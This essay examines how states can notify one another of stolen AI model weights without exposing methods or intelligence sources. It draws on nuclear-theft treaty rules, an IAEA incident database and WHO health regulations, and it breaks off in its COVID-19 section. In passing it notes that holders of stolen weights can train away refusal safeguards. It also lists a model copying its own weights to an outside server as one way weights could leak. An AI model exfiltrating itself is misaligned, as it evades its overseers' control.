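# Protecting Sensitive Security Information When States Notify Each Other of AI Breaches

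## What a notice of stolen AI model weights would say, and whom its details could help

A state sends a notice of an AI breach to tell another state, or an international body, that an intruder has obtained an AI model. The most serious case is the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and needs to run. A state that receives such a notice can use it to protect itself. But if the notice explains how the theft happened, other thieves can copy the method, and an adversary can learn where the sender's defences are weak or what its intelligence services can see. States face the same conflict when they report stolen nuclear material or a disease outbreak, as do software makers when they warn of a flaw that has no fix yet.

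Developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, spend heavily on computing power, data and research, and the weights contain the results. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government would detect and respond to AI-related threats, singles out the weights for protection for this reason. In some cases, a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Hardware may be an obstacle, since the largest models need specialised chips that a government would usually have but some other thieves would not.

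The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, so whoever holds the weights can train them away. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that this is cheap and that researchers had not yet developed safety training that withstands it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, states that stolen weights carry the same risks as those of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, and that the stolen weights potentially have no mitigations in place.

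A developer may not notice that its model weights have been stolen, because copying the files leaves the originals in place. Once the files are on the thief's machines, the developer cannot suspend an account, push an update or switch the model off. Police sometimes recover stolen uranium, but even a successful raid on the thief's servers would leave open whether another copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

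Other states therefore want to hear of a theft for reasons largely unrelated to recovering the model. A model with strong hacking or biological abilities and no safeguards threatens their hospitals and power grids as much as the victim's. Their laboratories may be the next targets, particularly if they use the same software as the laboratory that lost its model. If the stolen copy is running in a data centre on a state's territory, that state may be the only one with the legal power to shut it down.

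### The record of known thefts

Governments have very little experience to draw on. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts may still have occurred without being detected, confirmed or made public, and a government that learned of one through a secret source would have good reason not to disclose it.

At least one incident in 2026 came close. Fireworks AI, a US startup that runs AI models for other companies, was breached twice in October. In the first breach, intruders used the firm's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, they reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the firm's finding that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models"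 for a limited set of accounts. The phrase "incomplete models" is ambiguous. In *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, written for the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) takes it to mean a few customers' unfinished model weights, while Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, writes only of "AI-specific data".

If 杨's reading is right, this was a weight breach, meaning unauthorised copying of, or access to, a model's weights. It was a minor one, because the models were incomplete and belonged to customers of a hosting firm, and the intruders seem to have been after something else. 杨 describes a gang that steals and resells access tokens for AI services. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone stole a frontier model.

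Other cases in the news that year involved different kinds of taking. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) is about Linwei Ding, whose conviction was for stealing AI trade secrets. Trade secrets, a broad legal category, include designs and plans that would help a rival build a model, whereas the weights are the model itself. Distillation, in which a company sends huge numbers of questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers, is even less like weight theft. US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces an imitation while the original weights stay on the developer's machines, so a notice about it would not have to explain how anyone broke in to copy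 them.

### The example of State A

This section uses a hypothetical case because there is no confirmed theft of a frontier model to study. Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model from a developer in State A. The intruder got in through a flaw in software that laboratories in several other states also use, and the software's maker has not yet fixed it. The developer's own monitoring did not detect the theft. State A knows about the theft and how the intruder got in only because a secret intelligence source reported both. The source could not say who ordered the theft.

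State A decides to notify the states whose laboratories run the software, but it cannot rule out that one of them stole the weights.

### The parts of a notice

A full notice would contain eight kinds of information, which differ a good deal in who needs them and what harm they could do. The notice could help someone repeat the theft elsewhere (copycat risk), and it could reveal the sender's defences, remaining gaps or intelligence sources (exposure risk).

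| Part of the notice | Who needs it, and for what | Copycat risk | Exposure risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact and date of the loss | Governments and laboratories, to raise their guard and to know which weeks of their records to search | None | Usually low, but high for State A |
| The model and its dangerous abilities | Cybersecurity, health and police agencies, to prepare for the misuse that the model makes easier | None | Low |
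| Whether the leak is contained | All receiving states, to judge how urgently to act | Low | High if the intruder still has access |
| Method details: how the theft was done and which weaknesses the thief used | Laboratories with the same software, to block the same route | High until they have a fix | Moderate |
| Technical traces of the intruder, such as network addresses and fingerprints of files | Security teams, to look for the same intruder in their own systems | Low, with exceptions | Moderate, since they show what the victim can see |
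| Weaknesses still open | The software's maker, to write a fix, and its other users | High | High |
| Defences in place | Laboratories that want to copy them; few receivers need them urgently | Moderate | High |
| How the victim detected the theft | Receiving states deciding whether to believe the notice, and laboratories that could use the same technique | Low | Very high if the source is secret |

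The information in the first two rows is useful to almost everyone, and sharing it usually does the sender little harm. A developer may want to keep an unreleased model's capabilities a trade secret, but disclosing them would not help anyone steal the weights.

Some receivers need only these harmless parts. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks to run models, learned of the breach on November 2. Greig reports that it disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it held there. Because Notion's risk came from depending on the victim, it could protect itself by cutting the connection, without knowing how the intruders had got in. A laboratory that merely uses the same software as the victim has no connection to cut and has to find the vulnerability in its own systems.

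How specific that hole is depends on how the weights were stolen. If a dishonest employee carried them out, other laboratories learn a general lesson about whom they trust. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* also lists a model copying its own weights to an outside server as a possible cause of a leak, and in that case the lesson would be about controlling models. Only a flaw in shared software gives every other user the same thing to repair at the same time, which is why State A's method details are so useful to the other laboratories and so dangerous if they reach anyone who would exploit them.

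The table separates method details from technical traces more sharply than is possible in practice. Defenders can search their systems for a suspicious network address, which is of almost no use to an attacker. But a full record of what the intruder sent to the flawed program is close to a set of instructions for exploiting the flaw. Someone who understands the software therefore has to review each trace before it leaves the country, and the people who can do this are busy in the first days after a theft.

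A notice may also say whether the leak is contained, which can mean either that the intruder no longer has access or that the copy has not spread. A developer can often tell whether the intruder still has access. Fireworks reported, in 杨's account, no further successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after October 25. But a victim can say almost nothing with confidence about whether the copy has spread, so readers should be suspicious of a notice that calls a weight theft "contained" without specifying which meaning it intends.

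Early notices also tend to be wrong. When Fireworks published its first bulletin on October 9, it knew only that intruders had reached some secrets (passwords and similar keys) and had seen no sign that account or model data had leaked. A month later it added billing information, parts of datasets and the incomplete models to the list of what was exposed. State A should likewise expect to revisit what it withholds several times as it learns more. The later bulletin also shows how a sender can describe its defences without giving away much. Fireworks listed the kinds of repair it had made, such as replacing credentials and isolating infected systems. Such a list shows customers that repairs are under way but gives an intruder little help in choosing what to attack next.

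### What State A should send

People who work on AI security want more sharing of this kind of information. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among all the priorities they considered, behind a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI assets. The paper also recommends that governments pass classified threat intelligence to laboratories. However, the group of experts was small, and the paper concerns trusted channels between laboratories, industry and government, whereas the states that State A notifies may include the thief.

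Suppose State A reports only the loss and describes the model. Other laboratories would know to be careful, but they run too many programs to tell which one to worry about, and the thief could use the same route against them. If State A also named the product and advised laboratories to disconnect it from any machine that holds weights, they could protect themselves without understanding the flaw, though with some disruption to their work. However, a capable attacker who learned the product's name would know where to look for the flaw. A complete description would let laboratories check whether the intruder had already been in their systems and block the route in a more targeted way. It would also give every government on the list a working account of an unfixed flaw.

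If one of the recipients is the thief, it already knows the method. But it would learn from the notice that State A has discovered the theft, and roughly how much of the operation State A can see. It would also learn that the route is about to close, which gives it a reason to use the route on other laboratories quickly. Worse, the thief can compare the notice with what it did. If the notice mentions a step that left no trace on the developer's machines, the thief can conclude that somebody told State A and start looking for the source. In State A's case, even the bare fact of the loss would point to a source, because the developer's monitoring had picked up nothing.

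Copycat risk comes mostly from readers other than the thief. A receiving state that had no part in the theft may still have an intelligence service interested in a foreign laboratory, and an outsider may get hold of the notice if it leaks. Removing the thief from the list of recipients would do much to protect State A's source but little to prevent a second theft by someone new. State A cannot do this anyway, because it does not know who the thief is.

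### Three tools

The systems that states and security teams already use for reporting dangers rely on three sorts of rule to manage this conflict.

A withholding clause, like the one in the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material, lets the sending state leave information out of a notice. State A would most obviously use it to protect its intelligence source, which the other laboratories do not need to know to repair their systems. But only the sender knows what it has left out, so a government could just as easily use the clause to hide an embarrassing failure. If it also leaves out the flaw, the laboratories again have to guess what to repair.

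A handling clause lets the sender include the sensitive details and requires the recipient to protect them, for instance by showing them only to security staff at the affected laboratories. Security teams use the colour labels of the Traffic Light Protocol in a similar way. With such a clause, State A could send its method details to people who can act on them. The clause protects reasonably well against carelessness, but a receiving state could keep the document secret and still use it to break into a laboratory, deterred only by the prospect of trouble if somebody found out.

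A release trigger is a condition under which confidential information may be shared more widely, and the international rules on disease outbreaks contain several. For State A, the natural trigger would be the software maker's publication of a fix, perhaps with some days added for laboratories to install it. An earlier trigger might be needed if the flaw becomes public by another route, because secrecy would then keep the information only from defenders. These triggers suit details of the method, because the risk of copycat attacks shrinks as more laboratories install the fix. They don't suit information about the intelligence source, because a fix makes the person who informed State A no safer, and releasing that part of the notice may never become harmless.

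## Nuclear theft: Article 6 of the physical protection convention and the IAEA's practice

The main treaty with rules on notifying other states of nuclear theft is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM), which opened for signature in 1980 and entered into force in 1987. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of nuclear treaties and documents, reprints the text. The convention deals mostly with international shipments of plutonium and uranium, but its rules on theft also cover material in peaceful domestic use. When nuclear material is stolen, or there is a credible threat of theft, Article 5(2)(a) requires a state to take appropriate steps to inform, as soon as possible, other states that appear to it to be concerned and, where appropriate, international organisations.

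Article 5 does not list what such a notice must contain. States exchange information "as appropriate" to protect material under threat, check that a shipping container is intact and recover stolen material. To recover material, they mostly need a description of it and its last known location. Details of how the thieves took it would matter mainly for protecting other material, for instance if they had defeated a type of lock that depots in several countries use. Article 6 determines how much of this information the sender must reveal and what the recipient must do to protect it.

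### What the recipient must protect

Paragraph 1 of Article 6 requires each party to take appropriate measures to protect the confidentiality of information it receives "in confidence", either from another party or by taking part in an activity under the convention, such as a joint search. If the sending state does not make clear that it is writing in confidence, the recipient has no duty under this paragraph to keep the notice confidential.

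The measures must also be "consistent with their national law", so a recipient can promise only as much protection as its own law allows. If a court in the receiving country orders the government to show a notice to the lawyers of a man accused of smuggling, paragraph 1 gives the government no ground to refuse. The original convention also does not require parties to pass new secrecy laws. Article 7 requires every party to criminalize theft, fraud and threats involving nuclear material, among other acts, but not the leaking of a confidential notice. A sender that writes to ten states may therefore get ten different levels of protection, and would do well to find out the lowest beforehand.

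The wording is weaker for international organisations. When states give an organisation information in confidence, "steps shall be taken" to protect it, but the article does not specify who must take them. The most likely recipient is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's head keeps the original treaty, but the agency is not a party to it. In practice, a state that shares information has to rely on the organisation's internal rules.

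Paragraph 1 of Article 6 sets no end date for the duty of confidentiality. International health law sets conditions under which a confidential outbreak report may be shared more widely, but Article 6 has none, so its text gives no guidance to a recipient that wants to share an old notice.

### What the sender may leave out

Under paragraph 2, the convention does not require a state to provide information if national law forbids the state to communicate it, or if providing it would jeopardise the security of "the State concerned" or the physical protection of nuclear material. Paragraph 2 removes only the obligation, so a state that can rely on one of these grounds may still choose to send the information.

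National law is the broadest ground for withholding information, because the state sending the notice writes the law and does not have to show that disclosure would harm anyone. If its parliament has classified the layout of every nuclear store, the government may leave a store's layout out of the notice even when thieves have already published it online.

The state-security ground covers most exposure risk, such as revealing an informant inside a smuggling ring. The physical-protection ground comes closest to covering copycat risk. It is not limited to the sender's own material, so a state may withhold the method of a theft to protect a store with the same weakness in another country, even though the store's owner might be safer with the warning. Paragraph 2 does not require the sender to weigh the danger of disclosure against the danger of silence. Once a ground applies, the sender may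 leave the information out however badly a neighbour needs it.

Article 6 also does not specify who judges whether disclosure would do harm. The convention expressly lets the sender choose the recipients, since it informs the states that "appear to it" to be concerned, but Article 6 has no such phrase. A receiving state could therefore argue that the test is objective and that the sender applied it wrongly. If negotiation failed, it could take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice under Article 17, unless either state had opted out of those procedures when it joined. Such a complaint would be hard to bring, because the recipient would first have to know that the sender had left something out.

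### Whether paragraph 2 empties the duty to inform

One could object that paragraph 2 of Article 6 makes the duty in Article 5 worthless. A government could classify everything about nuclear security, including the fact that a theft has happened, and then withhold notice because its own law forbids disclosure.

Article 6(2) is better read as limiting what a state must say than as removing its duty to inform. A two-line notice giving the date and the missing quantity would satisfy Article 5(2)(a) and in most cases reveal almost nothing sensitive. The rest of the convention supports this reading. Where the drafters wanted to exempt a whole subject, they did so explicitly. Article 14 frees a state from providing information about criminal proceedings when both the suspect and the material have stayed on its territory and the material was in domestic use, but no similar provision exempts information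 about the theft itself. General international law also requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, and a secrecy law that blocked every notice would be difficult to reconcile with that duty.

The reply is a better reading of the treaty than the objection, and it works for ordinary thefts, but not for all thefts. Paragraph 2 applies to "any information", which includes the fact that a theft has happened. A state that knows of the theft only through an informant could honestly say that even two lines would jeopardise its security. A state that wanted to hide an embarrassing loss could say the same, and nobody outside its government could tell the two cases apart. The drafters could have reduced this problem, but did not set a minimum that a state must report whatever its grounds for withholding the rest.

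### The 2005 Amendment

In July 2005 the parties adopted an amendment that extends the convention to nuclear facilities and to sabotage. It entered into force in 2016 and binds only the parties that have accepted it, so two versions of Article 6 are now in use.

The amendment's main addition to Article 6 is a rule that a state that receives information in confidence from another party may provide it to third parties only with that party's consent. Under the original text, a recipient had to decide for itself whether it could show a notice to an ally and still claim to be protecting its confidentiality. The amendment also covers information given in confidence to states outside the convention, though with the same vague formula that "steps shall be taken". It extends the physical-protection ground for withholding information to nuclear facilities, so a state may leave out details that would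 endanger a reactor as well as those that would endanger fuel.

Under the consent rule, only the sender can allow the recipient to share information with third parties. This suits details about an informant much better than urgent warnings, because a recipient that wants to alert someone else has to wait for the sender's answer. The text also does not define "third parties". Another government clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a private company that runs a power station in the receiving state does, even though the company may be the one that has to tighten security.

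Besides the new Article 6, the amendment contains twelve "fundamental principles", which parties must apply as far as is reasonable and practicable. Under Fundamental Principle L, on confidentiality, each state should establish requirements for protecting information if its unauthorised disclosure "could compromise" the physical protection of nuclear material or facilities. The principle covers what a state knows about its own sites, whether or not anyone has sent a notice. Its threshold is also lower than that of Article 6, which lets the sender rely on harm only if disclosure "would jeopardize" security.

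A state that follows Principle L thoroughly will pass strict secrecy rules, which it can later cite under Article 6's national-law ground when it leaves information out of a notice. A drafter could easily miss this interaction. Principle L concerns only unauthorised disclosure, so the state can avoid the problem by naming in its law an official who may send protected details abroad after a theft. Without such a provision, the people drafting a notice may find in the first hours that nobody has the power to authorise sending those details.

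### How the IAEA defines sensitive information

Principle L does not specify which information deserves protection, but IAEA guidance fills in some of the detail. The IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025) is a late draft of the revised NSS 23-G, a guide that offers states nonbinding advice. It defines sensitive information as information in any form, including software, that could compromise nuclear security if someone disclosed, changed or destroyed it, or blocked its use, without authority. The definition therefore covers harm that involves no disclosure, such as a forged correction to a theft notice that could send police to the wrong border crossing.

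The draft leaves out information that matters only to the holder's operations or finances. The same exclusion would be useful for notices, because a company's fear of losing customers would no longer count as a security reason for withholding information. Article 6 has no such exclusion. Its national-law ground covers a company's trade secrets if national law forbids the government to communicate them.

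Officials also have to consider what a reader can piece together. The IAEA draft points out that information gets its meaning from context, which people can sometimes infer from enough pieces. The date of a theft, the name of a site and the model of an alarm may each be harmless alone, but together they show that a certain alarm failed at a certain site. The draft addresses this by grouping information into documents, files and other objects that staff can label and protect according to their value. A state sending a notice therefore has to check it as a whole, and against what it has already sent, before deciding that each line is safe.

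### Article 6 applied to stolen weights

Suppose an AI agreement copied the amended Article 6 and replaced nuclear material with model weights. State A, the hypothetical sender, knows only from a secret source that a theft took place through an unfixed software flaw. It could leave out the source under both the national-law and state-security grounds, and the flaw under the physical-protection ground. It would even have a fair argument for sending nothing, because reporting the loss at all would point to the source. Paragraph 2 would protect State A very well, but laboratories that run the same software might not learn of the flaw.

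Paragraph 1, with its consent rule, could persuade State A to send more. State A could describe the flaw in confidence, and the receiving governments would have to protect the description. But the people who need it most, the software's maker and the security staff of private laboratories, may all count as third parties. If every government had to ask State A for permission to share the description with them, the flaw would remain unfixed in the meantime. State A could avoid this delay by consenting, in the notice itself, to disclosure to the maker and to named staff at the affected laboratories.

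A more serious weakness is that paragraph 1 restricts disclosure but not use, so a receiving state could keep the information confidential and still exploit the flaw it describes. This gap is tolerable for nuclear theft, because a government that learns how thieves robbed a foreign depot would still have to get people past the guards to repeat the theft. With a working account of a software flaw, however, it could attempt an attack the same day from its own offices. An AI agreement would therefore need to expressly ban using the contents of a notice against anyone, though violations would still be hard to prove.

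### The Incident and Trafficking Database

States do not publish the notices they exchange in confidence, so outsiders know little about how Article 6 works in practice. They know more about the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB), through which states report nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. The IAEA set it up in 1995, after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling. The database is separate from the convention. The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023) state that reporting is voluntary and does not release a state from any duty under the convention.

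A report has two parts. Part 1 contains the basic facts, such as the date and place, the type of incident, the material and whether anyone has recovered it. Part 2 describes what happened and may later include the kind of thief, the motive and the state of the police investigation. The agency divided the form this way in 1996 so that states could restrict some of the data in Part 2.

| Reader | Part 1 | Part 2 |
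|---|---|---|
| Participating states | Yes | Yes, unless the reporting state restricts it |
| The IAEA's safeguards department and its emergency centre | Yes | Yes, unless the reporting state restricts it |
| International organisations such as INTERPOL | Yes | No |
| The public | Only as totals | No |

The form is a practical version of Article 6. A state can send Part 1 and restrict Part 2 until, say, a trial is over, so a sensitive detail does not have to delay the whole report. Other readers can also see, at least in principle, that a restricted Part 2 exists, whereas an ordinary notice gives no sign that a detail has been left out. However, the restriction applies to all other readers, so a state that wants to tell only its neighbour how a theft happened has to contact the neighbour directly, which the guidelines allow.

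If the reporting state does not restrict Part 2, up to 725 officials can read it, because each of the 145 participating states may give up to five people access to the database. The guidelines also encourage these officials to pass relevant incidents on to police, customs and regulators at home. Everything is for official use only, recipients must need the information for their work, and a state should not publish another state's data without that state's consent. Even with these rules, information that so many people can read is not very secure, and the IAEA does not treat it as highly secret. By default, it labels the contents "Restricted Information", a category that includes material whose release would merely be inconvenient or embarrassing, and it stores confidential documents elsewhere.

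The database is also too slow for emergencies. Its terms of reference encourage states to report within 24 hours if possible, but according to the guidelines they rarely do. Officials must first verify the facts, gather information from several authorities and obtain clearance. The IAEA runs a separate website, open around the clock, for urgent messages about nuclear incidents. After a weight breach, State A would first need an urgent channel of this kind. A two-part record like the ITDB's would be more useful later, when laboratories want to learn from past thefts.

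The IAEA publishes a factsheet of incident totals each year. According to NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry trade journal, the latest figures cover 4,626 incidents that states reported from 1993 to 2025. Of these, 359 probably or certainly involved trafficking or malicious use, 1,120 were unclear and 3,147 probably or certainly had no such connection. The total includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, more than half of them during authorised transport. Readers can learn from these figures that material needs better protection in transport, but not which country lost what or how the thieves got into a particular vehicle. Publishing totals can therefore give everyone a general lesson while the details of methods stay restricted, provided that there are enough incidents for the totals to hide each one. If there had been only one or two thefts of frontier models, a table of totals would come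 close to identifying the victims.

### What the low share of reporting states can show

In 2025, according to NEI Magazine, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents, so about three quarters of the participants reported nothing. Similar numbers of states reported in the two previous years, with 32 reporting 147 incidents in 2024 (IAEA, 2025) and 31 reporting 168 in 2023 (IAEA, 2024).

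The figures do not show that most states distrust the database to keep their secrets. Some of the silent states may have had nothing to report, though nobody outside knows how many. Others may have had incidents that the official who reports to the IAEA never heard about. The IAEA guidelines warn that police sometimes report cases under investigation only to the courts. Most reports also concern matters that need hardly any secrecy, such as the discovery of a radioactive object among scrap metal, and fear of leaks is unlikely to stop a state from reporting those.

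Pride and politics may explain more. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, says states are reluctant to admit that nuclear material is missing, and even to claim it when another country seizes it. Confidentiality does little to help if a state mainly worries about what other governments will think, because those governments read the report. Even if the state restricts Part 2, they can still see from Part 1 that it has lost something.

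The yearly totals reflect reporting habits more than crime or secrecy. The rise from 147 incidents in 2024 to 236 in 2025 came from reports of older incidents, and a jump in 2006 and 2007 came from a change in one state's practice. Better tests of confidentiality would be how often states restrict Part 2, particularly for thefts, and how often one state finds material that another lost and never reported. If states often restricted Part 2 and rarely failed to report losses they knew about, the two-part form would be working as intended.

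A confidential channel is not enough to make reporting routine. States have been able to restrict Part 2 for thirty years, yet in a typical recent year fewer than one participant in four has reported anything.

### Whether better protection makes states share more

More direct evidence comes from research on how states handle another kind of nuclear secret, their intelligence about other states' violations of nuclear rules. A government that finds a hidden enrichment plant often wants to expose it, but doing so may reveal the satellite, intercepted phone line or informant behind the discovery. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that an international organisation can ease this conflict if it can receive the intelligence, act on it and keep it from spreading.

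Their 2020 book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, and a draft chapter circulated earlier set out the theory more fully. In their account, the organisation works in three stages. First, it takes in the sensitive details and limits who may see them. Its experts then compare the details with other evidence, sometimes including its own inspectors' findings. Finally, it shares its conclusions with all members but leaves out the details that would expose the source.

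The checking stage helps a government persuade others without showing them sensitive details, which withholding clauses alone do not do. If the government removes those details and publishes the rest, which intelligence officers call scrubbing, its claim looks like manipulation because it lacks evidence and the government usually has a stake in the matter. Sharing the details only with close allies is safer, but it may not reach the governments whose votes matter. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the IAEA's Board of Governors, where the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but also need the support of Ghana and Estonia. An organisation with a reputation for neutral expertise can vouch for the claim to all of them.

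The draft chapter uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to show the disadvantage of making intelligence public. In 1962 the United States released its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba and gained much support. The following year, the CIA complained in an internal memorandum that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978, US officials had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They recognised that publicity would help other countries act against the programme, but kept the information to themselves.

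To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson compiled new data on intelligence disclosures, analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation, and used interviews and archives. They compared what states did before and after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, and found that member states shared more with the agency afterwards and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities worldwide fell. If they are right, a good handling clause encourages states to share information they would otherwise have withheld, as well as limiting the damage from information they would have sent anyway.

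However, comparing the periods before and after the IAEA's reforms requires some caution. Carnegie and Carson themselves say that the end of the Cold War opened the way for the reforms, and much else in world politics changed at the same time. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War would probably have made governments more willing to help inspectors even without the reforms. The researchers control for many other influences, but there is only one IAEA to study. Their data might also omit disclosures that the agency kept perfectly secret, and cannot include undeclared facilities that no one has found.

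The findings are also about information that hurts a rival. Carnegie and Carson expect a state to withhold information that incriminates itself or its friends, however well that information would be protected, because it gains nothing from disclosure. A notice of theft is often closer to this case, since it reveals the sender's own failure. The victim of a nuclear theft still has a selfish reason to notify other states, because its neighbours may catch the smugglers and return the material. The victim of a theft of model weights can't expect to recover them this way, so it has little reason to accept the embarrassment unless it hopes that other governments will act against the thief or the stolen copies.

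The theory fits better when one state learns by espionage that thieves have taken weights from a laboratory in another state. The informed state has no failure of its own to hide and may be glad to expose a rival, but its source is in real danger. State A's situation is between the two, because it would be reporting both its own developer's failure and a secret that its intelligence service had discovered. A trusted body could help protect State A's source by examining the evidence and confirming to the other states that the theft was real, without mentioning the source. The thief might still guess from the confirmation that State A had a source, but it would have less information for identifying that source.

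Such a body would itself be a target. Carnegie and Carson report that leaks from the organisations they studied were rare, but one official they interviewed admitted that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of their organisation's systems. The official still thought the system worthwhile because it kept out nearly everyone else. That reasoning works for commercial data in a trade dispute but not for an unfixed flaw, because the few states able to break into the organisation are also among those best able to use the flaw against a laboratory. State A would be wiser to brief a handful of the body's officials in person and have any papers it left behind locked in a safe, as Carnegie and Carson say is done with the most sensitive intelligence.

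## Disease outbreaks: Article 11 of the International Health Regulations

A state reports a disease outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. WHO, rather than the reporting state, then decides what to tell other governments and when. It does so under the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind nearly every country. The current version dates from 2005, and states amended it in 2024. The amended English text appears in Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatie*, a Dutch government publication. Article 11 of the IHR specifies what triggers the release of a state's information, which Article 6 of the nuclear convention (CPPNM) does not.

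### What a state must tell WHO

Each state has a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Officials assess a worrying outbreak with a checklist annexed to the Regulations. According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO's member states ordered, the state must report an event that meets at least two of four conditions: a serious effect on public health, an unusual or unexpected character, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. The state has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify WHO. On 2 May 2026, for example, the British focal point reported severe respiratory illness aboard a cruise ship, the M/V Hondius. By July, WHO (2026) had linked 13 confirmed or probable cases of hantavirus to the ship.

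After the first notice, Article 6 requires the state to keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" health information, such as laboratory results, the source and type of the risk, the number of cases and deaths, and the measures the state has taken. The state has to send only information it has, and to include the listed items only "where possible".

The IHR articles on reporting, verification and information sharing contain no exemption for national security or for information classified under national law. If an outbreak began in a military laboratory, the government could not lawfully hide that from WHO just because the laboratory is secret. The closest thing to an exemption is the definition of "health measure", which excludes law enforcement and security measures, so the government would not have to describe how soldiers guard the building. The CPPNM lets the sender leave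 sensitive details out, whereas the IHR mostly limit what WHO may do with them.

WHO uses news and other open sources as well as government reports. If it finds signs of a possible emergency, Article 10 requires it to ask the state concerned for verification. Within 24 hours, the state must acknowledge the request and provide the health information it has. WHO must also tell the state which reports it wants to verify. Disclosing the reports works well when they are newspaper stories, but it would be awkward if one came from a spy, because the request alone could reveal that someone had leaked information.

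### The four paragraphs of Article 11

Under paragraph 1, WHO must send all states, in confidence and as soon as possible, the health information they need to respond to a risk. It should also pass on anything that might help them prevent "similar incidents". WHO shares this information through the Event Information Site, a secure website for national officials.

Paragraph 1 does not define "in confidence" or specify what a recipient must do to protect a notice, so it is less detailed than the CPPNM's handling clause. In practice, most of the protection comes from keeping the number of readers small. In June 2020, PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, counted 109 users with access to the site across the region's 35 states, or about three per state, plus 52 of its own staff (PAHO, 2020).

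Paragraph 2 gives more protection to what a state reports itself. WHO may use such a report to verify and assess the event and to help the state. It may not make the report generally available to other states unless the reporting state agrees or one of four triggers applies:

- WHO's Director-General declares a public health emergency of international concern, the loudest alarm available to WHO.
- WHO confirms that the infection or contamination has spread internationally.
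- Evidence shows either that control measures are unlikely to stop international spread, because of the nature of the disease or the way it travels, or that the affected state lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- The movement of people or goods that may carry the disease is of such a kind and scale that states must apply international controls immediately.

The word "generally" in paragraph 2 arguably lets WHO warn a single neighbour before any trigger applies. The paragraph protects information that states volunteer under certain articles but, as worded, not their answers to verification requests under Article 10. A state that reports first therefore gets more confidentiality than one that waits until WHO learns of the outbreak from the news, which gives states a modest incentive to report.

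Under paragraph 3, WHO must consult the affected state about its intention to share information, but once a trigger applies, it can share the information even if the state objects. Before a trigger applies, WHO needs the state's agreement to circulate a report that the state volunteered. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* is therefore only partly right in reporting that WHO cannot publish information about an outbreak without the country's approval.

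Under paragraph 4, once WHO has shared a state's report with other states, it may also publish the information if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account. This allows WHO to correct rumours, but not to be the first to reveal an outbreak that a state has reported in confidence.

### Which states the amended text binds

The South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, reports that the amendments entered into force for most countries on 19 September 2025. Eleven states rejected them. The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, announced its rejection on 18 July, one day before the deadline, in HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). The United Kingdom adopted all of them, according to a ministerial answer to the UK Parliament (2025).

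The United States' rejection of the 2024 amendments makes little difference to Article 11. The main change to that article added "a pandemic emergency" to the first trigger. The amended text defines a pandemic emergency as a kind of public health emergency of international concern, so the addition does not let WHO release anything it could not already release. The United States remains bound by the older text, which has the same four triggers.

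It is less clear whether the United States is still a member of WHO itself. The US government announced in CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) that it had left on 22 January 2026, after stopping its funding and withdrawing its staff. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026) argues that the withdrawal has no legal effect yet. The United States joined in 1948 on the condition that it could leave with a year's notice if it met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year, and it has not paid. In May 2026, WHO's members agreed to suspend its voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million is still outstanding, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026). This suggests that they do not all accept that the United States has left.

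The IHR have continued to work for the United States throughout this dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Hantavirus Outbreak and Considerations for Congress* (2026) states that the country is still a party to the Regulations and that its disease control agency received notifications about the cruise ship through them. A system for AI notices could copy this arrangement by basing the duty to notify on a treaty that states can stay in after leaving the organisation that runs the channel. A state could then keep exchanging notices through the channel even if it left the organisation over a dispute.

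### The first weeks of COVID-19

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how the restricted and public channels worked under pressure. WHO's *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report -1* (2020) stated that its China office "was informed" of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, which sounds as though China had notified it. According to the fuller timeline that WHO (2020) published later, the office instead found a statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission.

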